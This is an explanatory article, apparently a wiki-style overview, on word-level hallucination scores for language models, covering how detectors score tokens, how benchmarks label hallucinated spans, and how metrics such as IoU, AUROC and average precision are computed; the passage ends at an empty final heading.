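# Word-level hallucination scores for language models and how they compare on marked spans

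## What is a word-level hallucination score?

A word-level hallucination score is a number given to each word of a language model's answer. A higher score means the word is more likely to be a hallucination, which is text that is false or that a given source does not support. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often mix correct and invented statements in the same fluent prose. Software can use the scores to highlight only the doubtful words for a reader or send only those to a fact-checker.

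The sentence "Ada Lovelace was born in 1815 in Bristol" has the right year but the wrong city, because Lovelace was born in London. An ideal score would be high on "Bristol" and low on the other seven words.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, formally define a detector as a function that takes a question and an answer and gives each token of the answer a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the token is more likely to be hallucinated. Other researchers allow any real number as a score. The scale matters little until someone sets a threshold, the score above which a word counts as hallucinated.

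### Writing one token at a time

A token is the unit a language model reads and writes, such as a short word, a piece of a longer one, or a punctuation mark. "Lovelace" might be split into "Love" and "lace". Researchers therefore compute most word-level scores by combining token-level scores.

The model writes from left to right. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far. The software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is then a product, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out:

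P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here each factor is the probability of one token given those before it. Suppose, with invented figures, that after "Ada Lovelace was born in 1815 in" a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "London", which is correct, and 0.1 to "Bristol". Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, picks "London". Random sampling picks "Bristol" one time in ten, and its low probability then indicates a possible error. A different model might assign "Bristol" 0.9. Greedy decoding would then always produce the error, sampling would produce it nine times in ten, and the high probability would give no indication that the word is wrong.

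Behind each distribution lie the hidden states, long lists of numbers that the model computes for every token position. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, consists of a stack of layers, and each layer adds two updates to the list. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the rule as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

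where h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ. The attention update brings in information from other positions; the feed-forward update works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model normalises the list, multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the results into probabilities that add up to one.

The hidden state at the second "in" of the Lovelace sentence thus produces the distribution from which "Bristol" comes. The model computes a hidden state for "Bristol" itself only after reading that token back as input. This later state can reflect how the chosen word fits the preceding text, which the earlier distribution could not.

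Attention weights are the third quantity a score can use. Each layer contains several attention heads, and at every position, each head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes the head's output as a weighted sum over those positions. When the model generates "Bristol", the weights give some indication of how much each head drew on "Ada Lovelace", on "born", or on a document in the prompt.

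### What an outsider can obtain

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, can read all three quantities. Users of a hosted model get at most the text, the probability of each written token and the probabilities of a few alternatives. When Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, OpenAI's interface gave them no more than five alternatives at each position. This data shows how probable the written word was, but users can only approximate entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over all possible next tokens, and they cannot see hidden states or attention.

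Several leading commercial models no longer provide token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for them unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which is possible with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic lets software written for OpenAI's service call its Claude models through a compatibility layer, but according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, that layer ignores requests for token probabilities and always leaves the matching response field empty.

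A researcher who has only a model's text can still score it. One way is to ask the model the same question again and compare the answers. Another is to feed the finished sentence to a second, open-weight model and record the probability it gives to each actual next token. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) used the second method to score biographies written by ChatGPT with 17 other models.

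Fadeeva and colleagues argue that such proxies give a biased measure of uncertainty, because the text may differ considerably from what the scoring model would have written itself. This is a serious problem for measuring the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. It matters less for finding false words, since a low probability for "Bristol" is some evidence of an error whichever model assigns it. Min and colleagues avoid the problem by using a separately trained detector that needs only the text of the question and answer.

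### From whole answers to single words

Researchers attach scores to units of very different sizes.

| Level | What receives a number | In the Lovelace sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | The complete text | One number for all eight words |
| Claim | One statement that can be true or false | "Lovelace was born in 1815"; "Lovelace was born in Bristol" |
| Entity | A short meaningful unit, such as a name, date or place | "Ada Lovelace"; "1815"; "Bristol" |
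| Span | A run of consecutive characters or tokens marked or predicted as hallucinated | "Bristol", or perhaps "in Bristol" |
| Word or token | Each word, or each piece of a word | Eight numbers, or a few more |

A single score for a long answer can't show where an error is. If 99 words of a 100-word biography score 0.5 and the remaining word, "Bristol", scores 5, the average is 0.545. A biography in which every word scores 0.545 has the same average but no suspicious word. Using the highest score instead of the average would flag the first biography, but the reader would still need the individual word scores to find the suspicious word.

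*SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same difficulty with the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", where the year should be 1903. The score for the whole answer is 0.52, which doesn't show what to correct. The scores for the separate parts are 0.08 for "Polish physicist", 0.12 for "the Nobel Prize" and 0.81 for "1901".

Claim scores narrow the search without finishing it. The two claims about Lovelace share most of their words, so a high score for the one about Bristol also falls on "Ada Lovelace was born". Fadeeva and colleagues deal with the overlap by a rule: if a token belongs to both a reliable claim and an unreliable one, their system does not highlight it. Applied here, the rule would leave little more than "in Bristol". Yeh and colleagues make a similar move when they label their data. From "He was born on March 9,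 1941, in Ramos Mejia" they obtain one true claim about the date and one false claim about the place, and they mark only "Ramos Mejia" as hallucinated. (They call any meaningful unit an entity, including ordinary phrases such as "strategic thinking".)

Scoring individual words has its own drawback. The word "Bristol" is an error only because the sentence says Lovelace was born there. Zhang and colleagues raise this problem for token scores in general. They argue that a false claim such as "born in Paris" is wrong as a unit, but token-level methods score each of its words independently. They add that the scores of function words like "was" and "a" carry no useful information. Marking only "Bristol" is a convention, but a practical one, because replacing that word corrects the sentence.

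### False text and unsupported text

"Hallucination" covers two faults, and a text can have one without the other. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes world factuality, or agreement with established knowledge, from source faithfulness, or agreement with a text supplied to the model. In the survey's example, a news item gives the title of Taylor Swift's album "1989" as "1988". A summary that repeats "1988" is faithful to the news item but false, while one that corrects the title is true but unfaithful.

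The same applies to the Lovelace sentence. If a user asks for a summary of a document that mistakenly states she was born in Bristol, "Bristol" is fully supported but false. If the document mentions only her birth year, a summary that adds "in London" is correct but unsupported. Two annotators, one checking an encyclopedia and the other checking the document, could therefore each correctly mark words that the other leaves unmarked. A score that does well against one set of marks may do badly against the other.

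Studies test for different faults. Yeh and colleagues and Fadeeva and colleagues check biographies against facts about the world. *CORTEX* (2026) concerns whether retrieved documents support the answers a model writes from them. Min and colleagues work mainly on mathematics, where a hallucination may be a faulty logical step or a wrong intermediate result.

### Uncertainty and error

Many word-level scores measure uncertainty, meaning how widely the model's probability is spread over competing continuations. Some of that spread has nothing to do with facts. After "Ada Lovelace was born in", the model might divide its probability among "1815", "December" and "London", because the sentence could go on to give the date or the place, and all three can lead to a true statement. Fadeeva and colleagues call this uncertainty about claim type or order. They distinguish it from uncertainty about surface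 form, as when "art" competes with "painting" to express the same thing. A model can have either kind of uncertainty without being more likely to make a mistake.

Uncertainty about a fact arises when probability is split between conflicting answers for the same slot, such as "London", "Bristol" and "Bath" for a birthplace. This spread does bear on truth, since most of the candidates must be wrong. But a token's raw probability mixes all these sources of uncertainty. If "1815" receives only 0.3 because much of the remaining probability went to "December" and "London", a score that counts every low probability as doubt about the fact will mark a correct year as a hallucination.

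Whether a fact is wrong is a separate question from whether the model is uncertain about it, though there is good reason to expect error and uncertainty to go together. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, so models produce plausible false statements where they lack knowledge. A model guessing a birthplace should then spread its probability over several towns. But a model can also be confidently wrong. Fadeeva and colleagues point out that it may have learned from false data. If enough web pages placed Lovelace's birth in Bristol, a high probability for "Bristol" would accurately reflect the training text, but the answer would still be wrong.

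Bad training data cannot explain every confident error. For *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues collected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, which they took as a sign that it knew the answers. They then put the same questions in a slightly different setting, such as the voice of a child with a school project or a scene of two students preparing for a test. When the model now answered wrongly, they measured its certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token and the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's. They found wrong answers with high certainty in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, and also many correct answers with low certainty. *HACK* (2025) therefore classifies hallucinations by knowledge and certainty separately.

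Even a word-level score that perfectly measured uncertainty about the facts would therefore miss some false words and mark some true ones.

### Families of scores

Most word-level scores belong to one of three families, which differ in what they read and what they cost.

The scores that take the least compute use the probabilities from a single answer. "Bristol" scores high if the scoring model gave the word a low probability, or if it spread its probability over many possible words at that point. Refined versions are designed to remove uncertainty about wording or to give more weight to the words that carry the meaning.

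Repeated sampling requires only the model's text. If a user asks ten times where and when Lovelace was born, and the answers keep giving 1815 but change the birthplace, the birthplace is suspect. According to Zhang and colleagues, such methods take 10 to 20 times as much computation as a single answer. Many also give one score for the whole answer, so a word-level version needs a further step to link the disagreement to particular words. Yeh and colleagues left out semantic entropy, a well-known method that groups sampled answers by meaning, because it scores only whole answers. Qi and colleagues class both probability scores and sampling as reference-free evaluation, since they use uncertainty or consistency as a proxy for truth instead of checking outside evidence.

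The remaining family consists of classifiers trained on hidden states or attention weights. A small classifier, often called a probe, learns from many answers with labelled words or spans and then scores new text. *CORTEX*, for instance, feeds features from a model's internal representations into a small neural network and trains it on token-level hallucination labels. Training can overcome the limits of uncertainty scores if the labels record errors directly. Zhang and colleagues instead label each span by the share of repeated samples that fail to support it, so their probe learns to predict disagreement between samples. A falsehood that the model repeats in every sample would therefore be labelled as supported.

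## Who decides which words are hallucinated, and do the annotators agree?

Testing a word-level score requires answers in which the hallucinated words are already marked. Some teams pay people to mark them. Others use a language model that can consult a reference text, or they compare several answers from the same model. Teams also differ on what counts as an error and where it begins and ends.

### Marks made by people

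In *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025) built Mu-SHROOM, a dataset for a competition in detecting hallucinated spans. It contains answers from 38 open-weight models in 14 languages. The organisers read Wikipedia pages and wrote one question for each, with a definite answer such as a number, place or name. They had models answer under various sampling settings, then kept one fluent, relevant answer per question that appeared to contain a hallucination. The test set has about 150 answers in each of ten languages and about 100 in each of the other four. Because the organisers looked for faulty answers, the share of hallucinated text in the set does not show how often models hallucinate in ordinary use.

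At least three annotators compared each answer with the Wikipedia page and highlighted the unsupported spans. Their instructions were to mark the fewest characters that needed editing or deleting to make the answer correct, and to focus on content words, such as nouns and main verbs, rather than function words, such as "in" and "the". They could open other Wikipedia articles but could not use any other source or their own knowledge. These instructions can conflict when an answer includes a true detail that Wikipedia omits, because the detail is unsupported but doesn't have to change for the answer to be correct.

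*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a corpus of nearly 18,000 responses from retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and a model writes its answer from them. Human annotators marked claims that the documents contradict or do not support. The responses come from six models, including Llama2-7B and GPT-4, and cover summarisation, question answering and turning structured data into prose. *LUMINA* (2025), a later study that uses the corpus, gives the split as 15,090 responses for training and 2,700 for testing.

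RAGTruth's spans can be much longer than the error itself. In one example, the source recommends 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures, and the marked span is "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". Only the two numbers need changing. Under Mu-SHROOM's rule, which is to mark as few characters as possible, annotators would mark only those numbers.

### Marks made with a language model

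Yeh and colleagues built their dataset, HalluEntity, from existing labels in FActScore, an earlier dataset of biographies written by ChatGPT. FActScore divides the biographies into single claims, called atomic facts, and labels each claim true or false. GPT-4o split 157 of these biographies into entities and used the atomic facts to label each entity. Yeh and colleagues then checked and corrected these labels by hand.

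The result is 18,785 entities with an average length of 1.63 words, and 15% of them are labeled hallucinated. That percentage is low partly because many entities are neutral words such as "he" and "on", which count as correct. Yeh and colleagues also counted by part of speech and found hallucination rates of 30.9% for proper nouns and 36.2% for numbers. The rate for prepositions was still 11.7%, presumably because some belong to longer entities that are partly false.

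In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) automated the whole process for PsiloQA. GPT-4o wrote questions and reference answers from Wikipedia passages, and 24 models answered the questions without seeing the passages. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the passage and the reference answer and tagged the words that disagreed. An automatic filter removed 6,575 items, including subjective questions and refusals to answer. The test set has 2,897 answers in 14 languages.

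This method is attractive because it is cheap. Rykov and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4o's labelling at $535 for about 70,000 answers. They estimate that the human span labels for RAGTruth's question-answering part cost roughly $3,000 for about 5,900 answers.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) wanted labels for long answers on many subjects, including legal cases and academic citations. They expanded LongFact, a collection of 2,280 prompts, into LongFact++, which has ten times as many. Each prompt asks for as many specific names, dates and numbers as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet picks out the entities in a model's answer, searches the web for evidence and labels each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information".

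Obeso and colleagues count the last two labels as hallucinated, so a correct but obscure date that Claude cannot confirm is treated as an error. They also acknowledge that the marked spans are often longer than the mistake. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final token, "02", may be wrong.

### One wrong word under two guidelines

In "Ada Lovelace was born in 1815 in Bristol", an annotator who follows Mu-SHROOM's advice on content words would mark "Bristol", which has seven characters. Another guideline might ask annotators to mark the same error as "in Bristol", the whole phrase that gives the place, which has ten characters including the space.

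Researchers often compare a detector's marks with the annotators' by intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters that both marked divided by the number that either marked. The choice of guideline changes the result for every detector:

| The detector marks | IoU if the annotator marked "Bristol" | IoU if the annotator marked "in Bristol" |
|---|---|---|
| "Bristol" | 7/7 = 1.00 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
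| "in Bristol" | 7/10 = 0.70 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
| The whole sentence | 7/40 = 0.18 | 10/40 = 0.25 |

The first two detectors swap ranks when the guideline changes, although neither is better at finding errors. The penalty grows as the wrong word gets shorter. If the year were wrong instead, a detector that marked "1815" would score 4/7, or 0.57, against an annotator who marked "in 1815".

### How closely the annotators agree

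The published agreement figures look comparable but measure different things. Those for RAGTruth below are as Rykov and colleagues report them.

| Test set | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mu-SHROOM | Three or more people per answer, by marked characters | 0.49 (English) to 0.87 (Italian) |
| RAGTruth | Two people per response | 91.8% by response, 78.8% by span |
| PsiloQA | Three people with one another, 100 English answers | IoU 76.8 out of 100 |
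| PsiloQA | GPT-4o with the pooled marks of those three people | IoU 71.0 out of 100 |
| LongFact++ | One person with Claude, 50 entities | 84% |
| LongFact++ | Claude with a known answer key, 100 passages | 80.6% of planted errors found, 15.8% of unchanged entities wrongly flagged |

Vázquez and colleagues call their Mu-SHROOM measure IoU, but it is more lenient than the usual version. For every character that at least one annotator marked, they calculate the share of annotators who marked it, then average those shares. If one of two annotators marks "Bristol" and the other "in Bristol", the ordinary IoU is 0.70. The Mu-SHROOM measure gives 0.85, because seven characters have a share of 1 and three have a share of 0.5. Two annotators who mark entirely different words still get 0.5.

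The lowest possible agreement is one divided by the number of annotators, so larger groups tend to get lower figures. If one person marks "in Bristol" and everyone else marks "Bristol", agreement is 0.80 with three annotators but 0.725 with twelve, even though eleven of the twelve made identical marks.

Group size accounts for part of English's low score, since some English answers had up to 12 annotators. Spanish, with six annotators per test answer, scored 0.51, and Chinese, with six on some answers, scored 0.58. The other eleven languages scored between 0.71 and 0.87. When Vázquez and colleagues recalculated the three low scores with fewer annotators per answer, agreement rose, but they conclude that group size does not explain all of the gap. Working conditions may explain some of the rest. English and Chinese annotators came from a large pool, marked about 20 answers each and had no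 briefing session, whereas in most other languages the same few people marked every answer.

The RAGTruth percentages show how much harder it is to agree on a span than on whether a response contains any hallucination. Neither percentage is corrected for agreement by chance. If two people each flagged a random 10% of responses, they would agree on 82% of them on average, mostly ones that neither had flagged.

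In PsiloQA, 76.8 is the average ordinary IoU between pairs of human annotators. For GPT-4o's lower figure, Rykov and colleagues compared its marks with every character that any of the three people had marked. A careful annotator who marked only "Bristol" would therefore lose points if one of the three had marked "in Bristol", so the lower figure does not prove that GPT-4o was a worse annotator than they were. Both figures come from English answers and don't measure the quality of the marks in the other 13 languages.

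The LongFact++ figure of 84% is based on 50 entities and a single human annotator. With so few entities, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 71% to 92%. The test with planted errors is more informative because the right answers were known in advance. Obeso and colleagues paraphrased Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 factual errors, and Claude found 729 of them.

### Labels taken from a model's own samples

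SpanUQ-Bench, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built to train and test their probe, has about 293,000 labelled spans from 20,000 prompts. Each label records disagreement between samples, but Zhang and colleagues ignore samples that never mention the claim. The model writes one main answer by greedy decoding and 20 more by random sampling. Claude Opus 4.6 splits the main answer into claims and judges whether each sample supports, contradicts or does not mention each claim. The label is then

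label = contradicting samples / (supporting samples + contradicting samples)

Suppose the main answer gives Bristol as Lovelace's birthplace. Six samples also give Bristol, nine give London and five don't mention a birthplace. The label excludes those five, so it is 9/15, or 0.6. If omissions counted as lack of support, it would be 14/20, or 0.7. Zhang and colleagues discard any claim that no sample addresses.

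The calculation uses no encyclopedia or web search. To compare the labels with the truth, five people outside the project judged 2,000 spans from Qwen3-14B's answers and had to cite an external source for every verdict. Only one person judged each span, so the study does not measure how often people agree.

| SpanUQ-Bench label | Spans | Judged false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 1,562 | 5.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 122 | 36.1% |
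| 0.4 to 0.6 | 66 | 47.0% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 81 | 72.8% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 169 | 87.6% |

Spans with higher labels are false more often. With a cut-off of 0.5, the label and the human verdict matched for 89.4% of spans. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.618, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Despite that overall match, almost two in five false spans had labels below 0.5, which marked them as probably reliable. Only 8.6% of the spans with labels that low were false, but there were enough of these spans that this came to about 147 of the study's roughly 373 false spans. Zhang and colleagues attribute these cases to errors that the model repeats across its samples.

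Conversely, 22.3% of the spans labelled 0.5 or higher were true. Zhang and colleagues examined 45 of these and found that the samples conflicted in 40. In those 40, the label correctly reflected the model's inconsistency about a fact that the main answer happened to get right.

### What label errors do to a detector's score

A detector's score can exceed the agreement between annotators. For the competition, Vázquez and colleagues counted a character as hallucinated if more than half the annotators had marked it, which removes many individual quirks. The best English system reached an IoU of 0.65 against these majority marks, although the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.49. Systems still tended to score higher on answers whose annotators agreed more, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.37 depending on the language.

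Wrong labels limit how well a detector that tracks the truth can score. If 200 of 1,000 entities were false (a made-up proportion) and Claude labeled them with the error rates from the planted-error test, it would mark 161 of the false entities as hallucinated and miss 39. It would also mark 126 of the 800 correct entities, so 44% of the entities it labeled hallucinated would be correct.

A perfect detector would flag exactly the 200 false entities. Measured against Claude's labels, it would appear to raise 39 false alarms and miss 126 hallucinations. AUROC is the chance that a random entity labelled hallucinated scores above a random one labelled correct, with ties counting half. The detector's AUROC would be about 0.75 instead of 1, or about 0.82 if half of the entities were false.

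Obeso and colleagues nevertheless report 0.90 for their best probe on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B. One possible explanation is that Claude makes fewer mistakes on ordinary answers than on passages with planted errors. Another is that the probe, which was trained on Claude's labels, learned to predict some of Claude's mistakes. For example, if Claude tends to reject obscure but correct names, giving high scores to all obscure names would improve the probe's result against Claude's labels but make it worse at identifying real hallucinations.

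## How are word scores turned into spans and measured?

A word-level detector produces scores, while annotators mark spans of text. To compare the two, software must match the model's tokens to the characters of the answer, combine the scores of tokens that belong to one word, apply a threshold and join neighbouring flagged words into spans. Each step can change a detector's result even though the scores stay the same.

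The table gives invented token scores for "Ada Lovelace was born in 1815 in Bristol". The only error is "Bristol". The scoring model's tokenizer splits it into "Br" and "istol", and also splits "1815" into two tokens.

| Word | Token scores | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Lovelace | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| was | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| born | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
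| in | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1815 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| in | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bristol | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

### Matching tokens to the text

Mu-SHROOM and PsiloQA store their labels as character positions. "Bristol" occupies characters 34 to 40 of the sentence, so "Br" covers 34 and 35, and "istol" covers 36 to 40. Character positions also let researchers compare scoring models that split words differently, such as the 17 that score HalluEntity's biographies.

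Spaces often cause small errors. Many models attach the space before a word to the word's first token. If the software marks the whole token, it marks the eight characters of " Bristol" instead of the seven of "Bristol", and the IoU drops from 1 to 7/8.

Some detectors are language models that read an answer and report what is false, but these models are bad at counting characters. Liu and Chen (2025), in *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, wrote prompts that did not require the model to count. They asked for 12 separate annotations of each answer and scored each token by the share of annotations that included it. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, used a separate stage to map the false content onto the answer after the model had found it. Searching for quoted text is not always enough, because if a model reports that "in" is wrong, the search can't identify which "in"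 of the Lovelace sentence is the error.

### Combining the tokens of a word

Yeh and colleagues score an entity by the mean of its token scores, while Obeso and colleagues use the maximum. With the mean, "Bristol" gets 0.50 and "1815" gets 0.60, so the correct year looks more doubtful than the wrong city. With the maximum, "Bristol" gets 0.80 and ranks first.

The maximum works better here because only one token has a high score. After "Br", the rest of the name is easy to predict, so "istol" gets a low score whether or not the city is right. Taking the mean would lower the word's score and make a wrong city harder to detect.

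Taking the maximum gives long spans more chances to get a high score by accident. In Obeso and colleagues' data, the median span in one model's answers has five tokens, and one span in ten has about 13 or more. If every token of a correct entity had an independent 5% chance of scoring above the threshold, a one-token entity would cause a false alarm 5% of the time, a five-token entity 23% of the time and a 13-token entity 49% of the time. Real token scores are not independent, which should make the effect smaller, but a detector that uses the maximum will still tend to flag long names and citations.

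Scores based on negative log-likelihood can also be summed over a word's tokens. Because token probabilities multiply, the sum is the exact negative log-likelihood of the whole word. It has the same bias towards long words.

### Choosing a threshold and joining words

With the mean and a threshold of 0.45, the software marks "1815" and "Bristol". Seven of the 11 marked characters are correct, and the IoU is 7/11, or 0.64. At a threshold of 0.55, the software marks only "1815", and the IoU is 0.

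If the scores are probabilities, 0.5 is an obvious default threshold. Vázquez and colleagues used it whenever a team in the Mu-SHROOM competition submitted probabilities without marking any spans. Other scores have no such midpoint. Negative log-likelihood, for example, ranges from zero to infinity, and a threshold of 0.5 would mark every token that the scoring model gave a probability below about 0.61.

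Researchers usually choose the threshold on separate labelled answers. Rykov and colleagues chose one threshold per language for the uncertainty scores they tested, using the 3,355 answers in PsiloQA's validation set. A single threshold for all 14 languages could work for some and fail for others, because a scoring model's uncertainty may be higher for every word of a language it handles poorly.

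A useful word score can still produce poor spans if the threshold is badly chosen. In Mu-SHROOM's English test, the team HausaNLP had a respectable rank correlation of 0.42 with the annotators but an IoU of only 0.03, the same to four decimal places as marking nothing. This is probably because the team's probabilities almost never exceeded 0.5, in which case a lower threshold might have raised the IoU.

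The last step is to join neighboring marked words into spans. At a threshold of 0.35, the mean scores mark "1815", "in" and "Bristol". These have 13 characters as separate words but 15 as one span that includes the two spaces, so joining them lowers the IoU from 7/13 to 7/15. A program that also bridges one-word gaps would produce the same span at a threshold of 0.45 by filling in the unmarked "in". Bridging raises the IoU when annotators mark whole phrases and lowers it when they mark as little as possible.

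### When the test supplies the boundaries

HalluEntity gives the detector the start and end of each entity, so the detector only has to score the hallucinated entities higher than the others. Obeso and colleagues do the same with the entities that Claude picked out, and they ignore the scores of all other words in long answers. In Mu-SHROOM and PsiloQA, the detector has to find the spans itself.

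Supplied boundaries make the task much easier. A high score on "Br" is then enough to catch all of "Bristol", provided the researchers use the highest token score in the span. A detector that has to find the span directly from token scores would mark "1815" and "Br" at a threshold of 0.45. Its IoU would be 2/11 (0.182), hardly better than the 7/40 (0.175) for marking the whole sentence.

The two kinds of test therefore measure different things. Software that highlights doubtful words for readers has no annotator to mark the entities, and readers will see any false alarm on an ordinary word. Obeso and colleagues' figures for long answers don't count those false alarms.

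### From claims down to words

Some detectors judge whole claims, so their judgments have to be converted into token scores. FActScore, which is also the source of HalluEntity's biographies, checks an answer claim by claim against a reference. To test it on PsiloQA, Rykov and colleagues had GPT-4o do the checking, then scored each token by how often it occurs in unsupported claims, with a cutoff of 0.5. They never marked tokens that occur in every claim or that were already in the input, presumably the question.

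In the Lovelace sentence, the claim about 1815 is supported and the claim about Bristol is not. "Ada", "Lovelace", "was", "born" and "in" are excluded because they occur in both claims, and "1815" is excluded because it occurs only in the supported one. This correctly leaves "Bristol".

The rule works less well on an answer with a single claim. One of PsiloQA's examples is "Lillian Richter was born in 1932", where Wikipedia gives 1915. Because there is only one claim, the wrong year occurs in every claim, and the rule taken literally would never mark it. Excluding input words causes a similar problem. If a user asks whether Lovelace was born in London or Bristol, the wrong answer "Bristol" is already in the question, so it would be excluded.

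Rykov and colleagues give no formula for how often a token occurs in unsupported claims, and the choice of formula affects which words are marked. For example, an answer might have three unsupported claims, each with its own wrong word. If a token's score is the share of all unsupported claims that contain it, each wrong word gets 1/3 and stays unmarked. If the score is the unsupported share of the claims that contain the token, each wrong word gets 1.

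On the French part of PsiloQA, this version of FActScore had an average precision of 71.1 out of 100 but an IoU of 10.2. Rykov and colleagues think such gaps show that the method finds the right regions but not their exact boundaries. The exclusion rules may have caused some of the missing marks.

### Building spans from grammar

A detector can also let the grammar of the sentence determine the spans. Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir (2025), in *Hallucination Detectives at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, built such a system for the English and Arabic parts of Mu-SHROOM. It works in five steps:

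1. GPT-4 receives the question and supplies a passage of relevant facts.
2. A semantic role labeller, a program that finds who did what, when and where, splits the answer into phrases. For Arabic, the better of two versions first runs a dependency parser, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically.
3. A natural language inference (NLI) model estimates how probable it is that the passage entails, contradicts or is neutral towards each phrase.
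4. The system computes a confidence score for the phrase from the scores that the answering model gave to its tokens.
5. It combines the two results and marks the phrase as hallucinated if the total is below 0.5:

combined score = α × entailment + (1 − α) × confidence

Here a low score indicates a hallucination, and α sets the weight of the entailment result. In the system's printed example, an answer says the swimmer Petra van Staveren won her medal "in the 2008 Summer Olympics in Beijing, China". The NLI model gives this phrase an entailment probability of 0.011. The phrase has a confidence of 0.111 and a combined score of 0.051, so the system marks all of it. These figures imply that α is about 0.6.

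The confidence of 0.111 is 1/9 to three decimal places, and the phrase has nine tokens if the comma counts as one, which is probably not a coincidence. Mu-SHROOM's files contain one raw score per token, for the token the model wrote, and none for the alternatives, which isn't enough to calculate a true probability. If the system instead scaled the nine scores to add up to one, their average would be 1/9 however certain the model was.

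In that case, the confidence score would measure only the phrase's length. With α at 0.6, a one-token phrase would need an entailment probability of 0.17 to pass, while a nine-token phrase would need 0.76.

Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir report that their system has an IoU of 0.358 for English, and for Arabic 0.205 without the dependency parser and 0.28 with it. The system scores lower in the competition's official ranking, with 0.214 for English and 0.076 for Arabic. Neither paper explains the difference. Both official scores are below those for marking every character, 0.349 for English and 0.361 for Arabic.

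Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir also used GPT-4 to check the marked English spans, and it agreed with 83% of them. This is weak support, since GPT-4 had also generated the reference passages. The method's use of phrases also limits its scores. In the Lovelace sentence, the natural phrase is "in Bristol", so even a correct detection scores only 0.70 if the annotators marked "Bristol".

### Measures of ranking

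AUROC, average precision and best-threshold F1 judge how well the scores put hallucinated items above correct ones. They need no threshold chosen in advance.

**AUROC** is the chance that a random hallucinated item scores above a random correct one. For the mean scores, it is 6/7, or 0.86, because "Bristol" scores above six of the seven correct words and below only "1815". For the maximum scores, it is 1.

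Easy words can inflate this figure. If the test includes only the entities "Ada Lovelace", "1815" and "Bristol", the same mean scores give an AUROC of 1/2, which is no better than guessing. "Bristol" still ranks below "1815", and the test no longer includes the prepositions and verbs that ranked below "Bristol".

AUROC also averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that would cause far too many false alarms. Obeso and colleagues therefore add the share of hallucinated entities that a detector catches when it wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, token entropy and semantic entropy both had an AUROC of 0.71, but at that false-alarm rate token entropy caught 30% of the hallucinated entities and semantic entropy caught 39%.

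**Average precision** (AP), also called AUPRC, depends on precision and recall. Precision is the share of marked items that are really hallucinated; recall is the share of hallucinated items that the detector marks. To calculate AP, a program goes down the list from the highest score, lowering the threshold as it goes:

AP = sum of (precision × increase in recall)

With the mean, "Bristol" is second in the list. Recall rises from 0 to 1 there and precision is 1/2, so the average precision (AP) is 1/2. With the maximum, AP is 1. AP drops quickly when correct items come near the top of the list, and the many harmless words at the bottom do not raise it. Yeh and colleagues consider this an advantage because many of those words are prepositions and conjunctions.

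AP depends on the unit it is calculated over. Rykov and colleagues use characters, which gives the mean scores an AP of 7/11 instead of 1/2, because "Bristol" has more characters than "1815". AP also depends on how common hallucinations are, so an AP of 0.4 is good where 15% of items are hallucinated and poor where half are.

**Best-threshold F1** combines precision and recall at a single threshold:

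F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Yeh and colleagues try every threshold and report the highest F1. For the mean scores, the highest F1 is 2/3, which a threshold of 0.45, for example, reaches by marking "1815" and "Bristol". Because they choose the threshold on the test data, a user who had to choose it beforehand could expect an F1 no higher than this.

### Measures of marked text

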